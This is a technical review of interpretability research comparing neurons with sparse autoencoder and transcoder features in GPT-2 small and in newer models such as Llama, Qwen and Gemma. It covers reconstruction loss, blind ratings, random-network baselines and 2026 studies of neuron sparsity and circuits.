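Some work on neurons continued, including the 2024 studies of universal and entropy neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of switching to learned features: researchers have to transform the model before they can study it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so part of the case for switching is now in dispute.

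### Turning 3,072 neurons into 32,768 features

An SAE takes a layer's activations, converts them into a longer list of feature activations, and tries to rebuild the originals from that list. If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations on one token, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $f$ holds the feature activations, $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, and the two $b$ terms are biases. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, a pattern of activity across all the neurons, scaled to length 1. Training minimizes

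$$L = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes feature activity, so that the SAE uses few features to describe each token. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The penalty discourages the SAE from copying the neurons. In the earlier example of contracts, recipes and chess, chess activates both neurons, giving the vector (1, 1). An SAE with one feature per neuron would rebuild this exactly with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A chess feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) would rebuild it just as well with a single activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If chess is common enough, training should produce the chess feature.

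The same penalty also makes the reconstruction consistently a little too weak. Once the chess feature exists, its loss is $(1.41 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1.41 - \lambda/2$. With λ = 0.1, the feature's value is 1.36 instead of 1.41.

OpenAI trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per layer on GPT-2 small's MLP activations after GELU. Each SAE represents the activations of 3,072 neurons using 32,768 features, for a total of 393,216 features across the model. The encoder matrix for a single layer has about 100 million weights, nearly as many as GPT-2 small.

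Neuronpedia lets visitors browse these features much as they browse neurons. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of feature 6 in layer 10 is that it responds to surnames and the names of brands or companies, but Neuronpedia shows no score for that explanation. Researchers who replace neurons with features have more units to explain, and they still have to check each explanation.

### Blind ratings in a one-layer model

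The comparison that persuaded many researchers used a much smaller model than GPT-2 small. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Their main SAE had 4,096 features.

One of the researchers rated 162 neurons and features without knowing which was which. To avoid judging only the strongest activations, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. The rater considered how confident they were in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the activations and the tokens the unit promoted.

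The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The 12 is for intervals of feature activation rather than whole features, but this difference in measurement can hardly explain such a large gap.

Automated tests gave the same result. Using much the same method as OpenAI, Claude explained features and predicted their activations significantly better than it did for neurons. When it used the explanations to guess which tokens a unit would promote, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

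One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. At high activations the share rises to 98%. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, has a feature whose activations correlate with this one's at 0.91.

The ratings are limited because they come from one person on the research team and exclude 460 features that never or almost never fired. The features also outnumbered the neurons eight to one, so they could be narrower and easier to describe.

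*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) provides some evidence against that last explanation. In small Pythia models, learned features scored higher than the baselines even when the dictionary had fewer features than the activations had dimensions. They also scored higher when the test used only random passages, although all scores fell. The advantage was clearest in the early layers, so it may be smaller in the middle and late layers, where GPT-2 small's neurons are hardest to interpret.

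None of these results measures how much more readable OpenAI's features are than GPT-2 small's own neurons. A blind comparison of the two in layers 3 to 11 would measure this directly and would be fairly easy to run.

### Transcoders on GPT-2 small

An SAE describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. If a feature is a mixture of hundreds of neurons, then explaining why it fired means following hundreds of GELUs at once. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the whole MLP block. It uses the block's input $x$ to predict the block's output:

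$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \lVert \text{TC}(x) - \text{MLP}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is again a feature's activation. The formula is nearly the same as for the original MLP block, but with more hidden units and a penalty that keeps most of them at 0.

Because each feature reads and writes along a fixed direction, its direct effect on a later feature is easy to calculate. If feature $i$ fires at $f_i$, writes along $d_i$, and a later feature reads along $e_j$, the contribution is

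$$f_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The part in parentheses is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature fires at 4, the later feature's input rises by 2, ignoring normalization.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a transcoder for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They compared transcoders with SAEs in layer 8 over a range of sparsity penalties λ and found that both lost about the same amount of accuracy at a given sparsity. If anything, transcoders did slightly better.

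Replacing MLP blocks in many layers at once did more damage:

| Version of GPT-2 small | Average loss on web text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 36 |
| Transcoders in layers 1 to 10 | 4.06 | 58 |
| Transcoders in all 12 layers | 4.23 | 69 |

The transcoders for layer 0 and layer 11, which contains the entropy neurons, had larger errors than those for the other layers. Dunefsky and colleagues guess that layer 0 may act mostly as an extension of the token embeddings, and that layer 11 may do something similar for the output.

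The interpretability results for GPT-2 small come mainly from layer 8. The researchers looked at the strongest activations of 30 features in that layer, skipping any that fired less than once per 10,000 tokens. Only one had no visible pattern. Five responded to a single token in any context, four to different forms of one verb, and the remaining 20 to something more complex. These features look far more interpretable than middle-layer neurons do in most accounts, but the researchers did not rate the features blind or rate any neurons for comparison. They also rated 50 features in Pythia-410M, a larger model, and concluded that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features.

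#### A feature explained without its examples

Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to explain layer 8 features without reading the text that activated them. In one of these nine blind case studies, feature 355 had an activation of 11.91 on the 37th token of the unread passage. The researchers traced the feature's inputs back to layer 0 and listed the vocabulary tokens that activate the features they found there.

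The inputs from the current token came from semicolon features. Those from earlier tokens came from features for years such as 1973 and for an open parenthesis, and from a layer 6 feature that seemed to respond to surnames. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons between academic citations, as in "(Smith 1973; Jones 1985)." They then looked at the strongest examples and found that they were right, but the feature also fired more weakly on semicolons in other parentheses, which their explanation had missed.

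The method didn't always work. The researchers failed to guess that another feature fired on economic statistics. Still, these studies trace a middle-layer unit back to the words that activate it, and nobody has done that for an individual MLP neuron in layers 3 to 9 of GPT-2 small.

#### Larger replacements

Later transcoders came closer to reproducing the original MLP. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from input to output so the features don't have to reproduce the MLP's linear part. Across dictionaries of 32,768 to 131,072 features, skip transcoders were more interpretable than SAEs and increased the model's loss less.

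In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several later layers instead of just its own. *Circuit Tracing* used one to replace the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text. They have 589,824 features in total, or 16 for every MLP neuron in the model.

All of these methods leave the attention heads in place. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (November 2026) set out to replace every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with sparse features, then find the features responsible for a chosen behavior. This takes three kinds of transcoder. One reproduces the MLP blocks, another the information that attention heads move, and a third where the heads attend.

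The third kind has separate features for queries, which represent what the current token is looking for, and keys, which represent what earlier tokens offer. Typically 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in the later layers. For each head, the predicted attention score is

$$\hat S = \frac{\hat q \cdot \hat k}{8}$$

where $\hat q$ and $\hat k$ are the query and key rebuilt from those features. If this works, researchers could follow a prediction from the input to the output without meeting an unexplained component. But replacing only GPT-2 small's MLP blocks already nearly doubled its perplexity in Dunefsky and colleagues' test, and every additional replacement is another possible source of error.

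### How much the reconstructions miss

The standard measure of an SAE's accuracy can make a large error look small. It compares the damage from inserting the SAE with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.6, which rises to 5.6 when the layer is zeroed and to 3.8 with the SAE in place. The SAE has recovered 90% of the loss. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss to 13.6 instead, the same SAE would have recovered 98%, even though the loss with the SAE in place would still be 3.8.

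Bricken and colleagues' main SAE recovered 79% in their one-layer model. A dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%, which suggests that larger dictionaries recover more. They warn that the percentages may still be misleading, because each further gain is likely to require more and more features.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed judging an SAE by how much training a model would need to perform only as well as one with the SAE inserted. By that measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually wasted more than 90% of the model's training compute, and sometimes more than 99%. The loss could be greater when tracing a circuit, which may require SAEs in several layers.

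Two researchers replied. leogao basically agreed and called the usual percentage misleadingly high, but added that accuracy should be weighed against how well people can explain the features. Neel Nanda also thought the objection was true, but said it is hard to convert a loss into an amount of training. He guessed that SAEs could still be useful. That seems reasonable for finding a few features that matter, but it doesn't help much with a complete account of GPT-2 small.

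The estimate doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, because an error in one MLP layer leaves everything else in the residual stream intact. That also makes a single-layer test too easy to pass. Dunefsky and colleagues noticed that replacing an MLP block's output with its average didn't raise GPT-2 small's loss much, perhaps because training with dropout gave the model backup mechanisms. A transcoder could therefore miss a lot of what the block does and still leave the predictions nearly unchanged.

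The SAE's reconstruction error, the vector $a - \hat a$, has no description. Part of it is shrinkage caused by the penalty, and part may consist of features too rare for the dictionary to include. Suppose a layer has 10,000 rare features, each present on one token in 100,000 and each lowering the loss on that token by 2. Together they lower the average loss by 0.2. A dictionary missing 5,000 of them would raise the average loss by only 0.1.

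A larger dictionary would have room for more of the rare features, but a list of features may not suit some computations. In an example from an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a transcoder can represent addition as a lookup table with features for different pairs of numbers, but this misses the structure that lets a model add numbers with a few simple transformations. The update suggests that capturing all of a model's computation this way would probably take an "astronomical number of features," and proposes a mixture of linear transformations instead. GPT-2 small's comparison of years may raise the same problem, since a feature for each start year could reproduce the answers without showing how the model uses the order of the years.

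### Readable features in random networks

A feature can also be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before any training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

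Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones on which the feature fired. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models.

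This seems to happen because random networks preserve the identity of the input tokens. An SAE can find a feature for one particular word, and "fires on this word" describes that feature very accurately. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, but in the random models they still fired on only one or a few. The usual scores don't reflect that difference. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but recommend comparing them with scores from random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

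Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and they couldn't make much sense of the rest. Their second line of evidence was that the SAEs were trained only on the activations, not on what the model did with them. When a feature for Arabic script also promotes Arabic characters, the match therefore can't come from the training text alone.

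In GPT-2 small, the simplest features are therefore the least informative. Of Dunefsky and colleagues' 30 features in layer 8, five respond to a single token, and a random network might contain similar features. The semicolon feature is much better evidence because its inputs combine punctuation, years and surnames from several positions.

### What a dictionary reveals about one neuron

An SAE trained on MLP activations can also be used in reverse, to split up a neuron. The activation of neuron $j$ is approximately

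$$a_j \approx b_j + \sum_i W_{d,ji}\, f_i$$

where $W_{d,ji}$ is the neuron's weight in feature $i$, and $b_j$ is its entry in $b_d$. Suppose a neuron fires at 5.0 on some token. A chess feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.8 contributes 3.2, a sports feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and the bias adds 0.2. That accounts for 4.6, leaving 0.4 unexplained. Repeating this over a large body of text would give a list of the features behind the neuron's activity, including the weaker ones that its top passages leave out. Neuron 437 of layer 6, with its four conflicting explanations, would be a good one to try.

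Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature shows what such a list might reveal. The neuron that correlates with it most strongly responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. When the researchers searched every neuron's top 20 passages for Arabic script, they found only one passage, so someone examining neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed the feature. Yet 27 of the model's 512 neurons had a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude in the feature, and the three largest of these weights were negative.

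The list depends on the size of the dictionary, though. One of the larger SAEs in the same study had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. A neuron that contributes to all of them would seem to have one meaning in a small dictionary and dozens in a large one, so we can't use an SAE to determine how many things a neuron responds to. We would also need an ablation to test whether the model depends on that neuron for any of its features.

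A transcoder reveals even less about individual neurons, because it is trained only on the MLP block's input and output. Replacing a neuron in GPT-2 small with two copies whose output weights are halved would change neither the function the block computes nor the transcoder's training data.

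## Neuron studies in larger models and what they imply for GPT-2 small

In 2026, several groups re-examined individual neurons and found them easier to interpret than work from 2022 and 2023 had suggested. The main models they studied have 8 to 35 billion parameters, at least 65 times as many as GPT-2 small, and use a newer kind of neuron. Many of GPT-2 small's neurons may therefore be unexplained either because researchers lacked good enough tools when they studied the model, or because older and smaller models have messier neurons.

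### A grammar circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested the common belief that a circuit of neurons has to be much larger than a circuit of SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the correct next word is "like", not "likes". They paired each sentence with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 new pairs to test the choice.

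They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two verb forms' logits. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the rest to their average activations, while the attention heads ran as usual. Faithfulness measures how much of the gap survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{full}}$ is the gap in the intact model, $m_{\text{none}}$ is the gap with every neuron set to its average, and $m_{\text{circuit}}$ is the gap when only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations. If these are 5, 1 and 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and the other neurons left unchanged. It should be close to 0, because a gap that remains without the circuit must come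 from neurons the circuit missed.

A circuit of about 200 neurons got almost perfect scores on both measures, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Two hundred neurons is about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, though a neuron counts twice if it matters at two positions in the sentence. The test sentences followed the same four patterns as the sentences used to choose the neurons, so the circuit may not cover agreement in ordinary text.

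The result depended on two choices of method, one of which was what to count as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute the reduction to the activations' privileged basis, which the output lacks.

The other choice was the attribution method, which estimates each neuron's effect. Integrated Gradients moves an activation in small steps (ten in this study) from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original, and averages how strongly the verb gap responds. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. A newer method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current settings, so that a single backward pass gives every neuron's score:

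$$\text{score} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the neuron's activations on the original and partner sentences, and the last factor is the change in the verb gap per unit of activation in the frozen model. Switching to RelP removed the remaining difference between neurons and SAE features. Part of the evidence that neuron circuits were very spread out was therefore an artifact of how researchers had measured them.

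Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, 257 neurons had high scores. They picked out 23 with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital." Multiplying each group's activations by a factor chosen for that group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

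Neuron 8079 in layer 23 could by itself switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the set. In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues had found no task on which swapping one neuron was enough. But the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit are not in any of the six groups. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

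### Poles and offshoots

Neurons in Llama and most other recent models multiply two numbers to get their activation, like those of OLMo-7B:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a function similar to GELU. The first factor, the gate, is close to zero unless its input is positive, while the second factor can have either sign. A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly negative activation, which flips the sign of the output weights it adds. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles," each of which may have its own function.

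In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these have minor offshoots into related topics. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained. The essay mentions similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata cautions that the shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

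With 90% of poles clean, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have two clean poles if a neuron's poles were clean independently of each other. A neuron's two clean poles could still have unrelated functions. GPT-2 small's neurons have only one pole worth counting, because GELU never goes below about −0.17.

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. We can't attribute the difference between 1.7% and 90% to better tools alone, because the model and the standard for "interpretable" also changed.

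The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization." As training continues, a neuron starts responding to inputs closely related to those it already detects, and then to inputs related to those. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself," where the two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for the kind of arbitrary mixture that superposition would predict.

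Neuron 2478 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small responds to games but also to "netbook" and "C++." It could have grown this way, from games to computer games to computers. That is only a guess, and a weakness of the idea is that a few steps of association can connect almost any two topics. Testing it fairly would require following the neuron through training. OpenAI released only the finished GPT-2 small, but researchers could look for similar growth in the checkpoints Stanford saved of the retrained copies.

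The essay's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network and the source of the standard example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same.

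Cammarata trained the improved network at sizes spanning a factor of 300 and found it readable throughout, though the smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. This suggests that small size alone would not make GPT-2 small unreadable. But its architecture dates from 2019 and might make it unreadable, as an older architecture did for the original InceptionV1.

### Weak activations, modes and descriptions

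Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, followed the essay with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks (experts) and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. When the team zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was in the highest or lowest 3% of its values.

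This matters for Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-2 XL explanations, which counted even the faintest activations as firing. If those activations hardly affect the predictions, a description can leave them out without losing much. However, a small change in average loss can mask large effects on a few tokens. If zeroing weak activations raised the loss by 2 on one token in 1,000 and did nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by just 0.002.

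Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things a neuron does when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes." Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, and the team accepts that some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

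Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B, where neurons in layer 5 averaged about five groups of meanings. The two studies used different models and also counted different things. Liu and colleagues grouped written descriptions of when a neuron fires, while Tigges and colleagues grouped what the neuron does in the model. Two unrelated topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same causes and effects in both. Neither count is wrong, but a neuron with one mode may still have top passages with no obvious theme.

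For the descriptions, AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote up what they found. The team tested the results in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation of the neuron based on the description, at high activations, recovered 73% of the damage that a simulation could restore after the researchers removed the neuron.
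- The descriptions were good enough to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because a vague description such as "sports" would separate most sports passages from random text without identifying which sport or which word matters. The second is harder. If removing a neuron causes 10 units of damage and a simulation could restore at most 8, a score of 73% means the description restored about 5.8. This score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's similar ablation score, which averaged only 0.3 on random text even for its best explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, because OpenAI's test wasn't limited to high activations.

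### One output for several triggers

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, focused on neurons' outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28 promotes "John" as a prediction in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking at the texts that activate the neuron would see software and scripture and probably call it polysemantic. Its automated description, from Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention John.

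They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a neuron's output. A Jacobian records how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier vector changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text, which gives one matrix for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Unlike the unembedding matrix, the lens accounts for the effects of later layers, but only on average, so it could misrepresent a neuron that matters in a few unusual contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also found that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and built an improved version that mostly discards those positions.

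Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Most older reports of polysemantic neurons described what makes a neuron fire, so this finding doesn't contradict them. A neuron can have many triggers and still make one kind of contribution, because it always adds the same vector, with only the size and sign changing.

The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If GPT-2 small works this way, its middle-layer neurons should be easier to interpret from their weights than their distance from the output suggests. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

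In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their triggers and outputs, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and steered the models' behavior about as well as trained methods did. A neuron can be useful for these tasks without a complete description, so these results don't measure what share of neurons is interpretable.

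### How much of a prediction the neurons explain

Cammarata's essay drew strong criticism as well as praise. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the basic problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field.

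Potts's first point applies well to Cammarata's 90% figure, which comes from preliminary audits in an essay presented as a working hypothesis, but less well to the ablations and simulations that Tigges and colleagues published a month later. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because we can know what each part does without knowing how thousands of parts together produce an answer.

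In another Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are repeatedly influential on the same prompts. They recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer for each of about ten million prompts and linked neurons that appeared together unusually often. They then used a program to divide the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

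One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an." The researchers measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the other neurons in those layers, 86,006 in all, gave only 0.053 when the six were kept along with four neurons that are nearly always influential. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage. If GPT-2 small has similar groups of neurons with overlapping effects, tests that switch off one neuron at a time will miss most of them.

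The method found thousands of communities, but they covered only a small part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, some community accounted for the MLP contribution of at least one layer. For at least twelve layers, the figure was 3.3%. The other prompts may depend on larger groups, or on groups the search missed.

The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, because an explanation is valuable for predicting what a model does in new situations. The author proposes testing on random strings of words, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and "glitch tokens" that trigger strange behavior. The best-known glitch token, "SolidGoldMagikarp," comes from GPT-2's vocabulary. The proposal is reasonable, since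 the interpretation of a BERT unit can change considerably even between four ordinary sources of text.

### Smaller models use a larger share of their neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one large model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron, as in GPT-2 small. For each model, the study measured what share of the neurons had to stay on for each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%.

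In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5% in the 27-billion-parameter one. The number of neurons still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
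| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The smallest Gemma is closer in neuron count to GPT-2 small than its parameter count suggests. If 14,000 neurons are 37.9% of its total, it has about 37,000 neurons, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 36,864. If GPT-2 small needed the same share, it would use about 14,000 neurons per token, or nearly 1,200 in each layer. Explaining one prediction would then involve far more neurons than anyone could read about, even if each had a clear function.

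An allowance of 2.9% also lets a weaker model's loss rise by a larger absolute amount. GPT-2 small's loss in Dunefsky and colleagues' test was 3.59, so it could rise by about 0.10, which would increase perplexity from 36 to 40. A loss of 2 could rise by only 0.06. Small models needed a larger share of their neurons even though their loss was allowed to rise more.

The study also found that the 92.2% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends partly on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left intact a shared expert that processes every token. If the shared expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, still a far smaller share than the smallest Gemma needed.

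Routers can also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons responded strongly to only a few distinct tokens, largely because the router had sorted the tokens first. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study doesn't include this check for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. GPT-2 small has no router, so each of its neurons processes every kind of token.

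None of this shows that small models have less interpretable neurons. A model could need 14,000 neurons for a token, and each neuron could still have a simple description. inneratom-ai's planned labeling study, which will test Cammarata's 90% claim, should be more informative on this question.

### Gates, training and an untested model

Unlike all of these models, GPT-2 small has no gates, and gates can make activations sparse through multiplication alone. If a neuron's inputs were meaningless random draws from a normal distribution, the strongest 7.8% of activations in a layer like GPT-2 small's, with GELU simplified to ReLU, would make up about 57% of the total squared activation. In a gated layer, where each activation is a product of two random numbers, they would make up about 79%. Removing weak activations could therefore harm a gated model less than GPT-2 small, even if the gated model's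 neurons were no more meaningful.

Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may also let models store more features without becoming less sparse. A gated neuron multiplies two factors, so it can require a separate condition for each before it fires strongly. A GPT-2 neuron sums its evidence, so a lot of one kind can make up for a lack of another. This would give GPT-2 neurons more accidental triggers, though nobody seems to have measured the effect by training otherwise identical language models with and without gates.

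GPT-2 small's training also differs, in that OpenAI used 40 gigabytes of text and dropout. Dropout may have led several neurons to have the same function, which would make single neurons less important without necessarily making them harder to describe. It would also inflate the results of a sparsity test, because the remaining neurons could compensate for the removed ones. A sparsity test on GPT-2 small should also compare zeroing the weak neurons with setting them to their average activations, because zeroing also removes the steady contribution of neurons whose activations are usually slightly below zero.

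Linsefors (2026) makes a more general argument in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects models to compress features into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons, partly because compressing them in both places would create too much interference and partly because compression is more necessary in the stream. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, compared with 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, so the same reasoning would apply. But Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained models working near full capacity, and the argument is a prediction about typical transformers rather than a measurement of GPT-2 small.

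The retrained copies provide the most direct evidence against simply applying the 90% figure to GPT-2 small. Most of their neurons had approximately normally distributed pre-activations, with no clear boundary between on and off, and this result doesn't depend on the quality of any explainer. However, the distribution of a neuron's pre-activations doesn't show what the neuron writes to the residual stream, and a neuron with no obvious trigger might still have one clear effect.

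None of these studies includes OpenAI's GPT-2 small, and nobody appears to have repeated their audits on it. Applying the same agents, J-lens and mode analysis to its 27,648 middle- and late-layer neurons would take much less work than the Qwen research did. The 270-million-parameter Gemma would be a good comparison because it has about the same number of neurons. If the tools explained most of Gemma's neurons but few of GPT-2 small's, the cause would have to be GPT-2 small's older architecture or training. If they explained most neurons in both models, the low scores of 2023 would mainly be due to the limits of the tools researchers had then.
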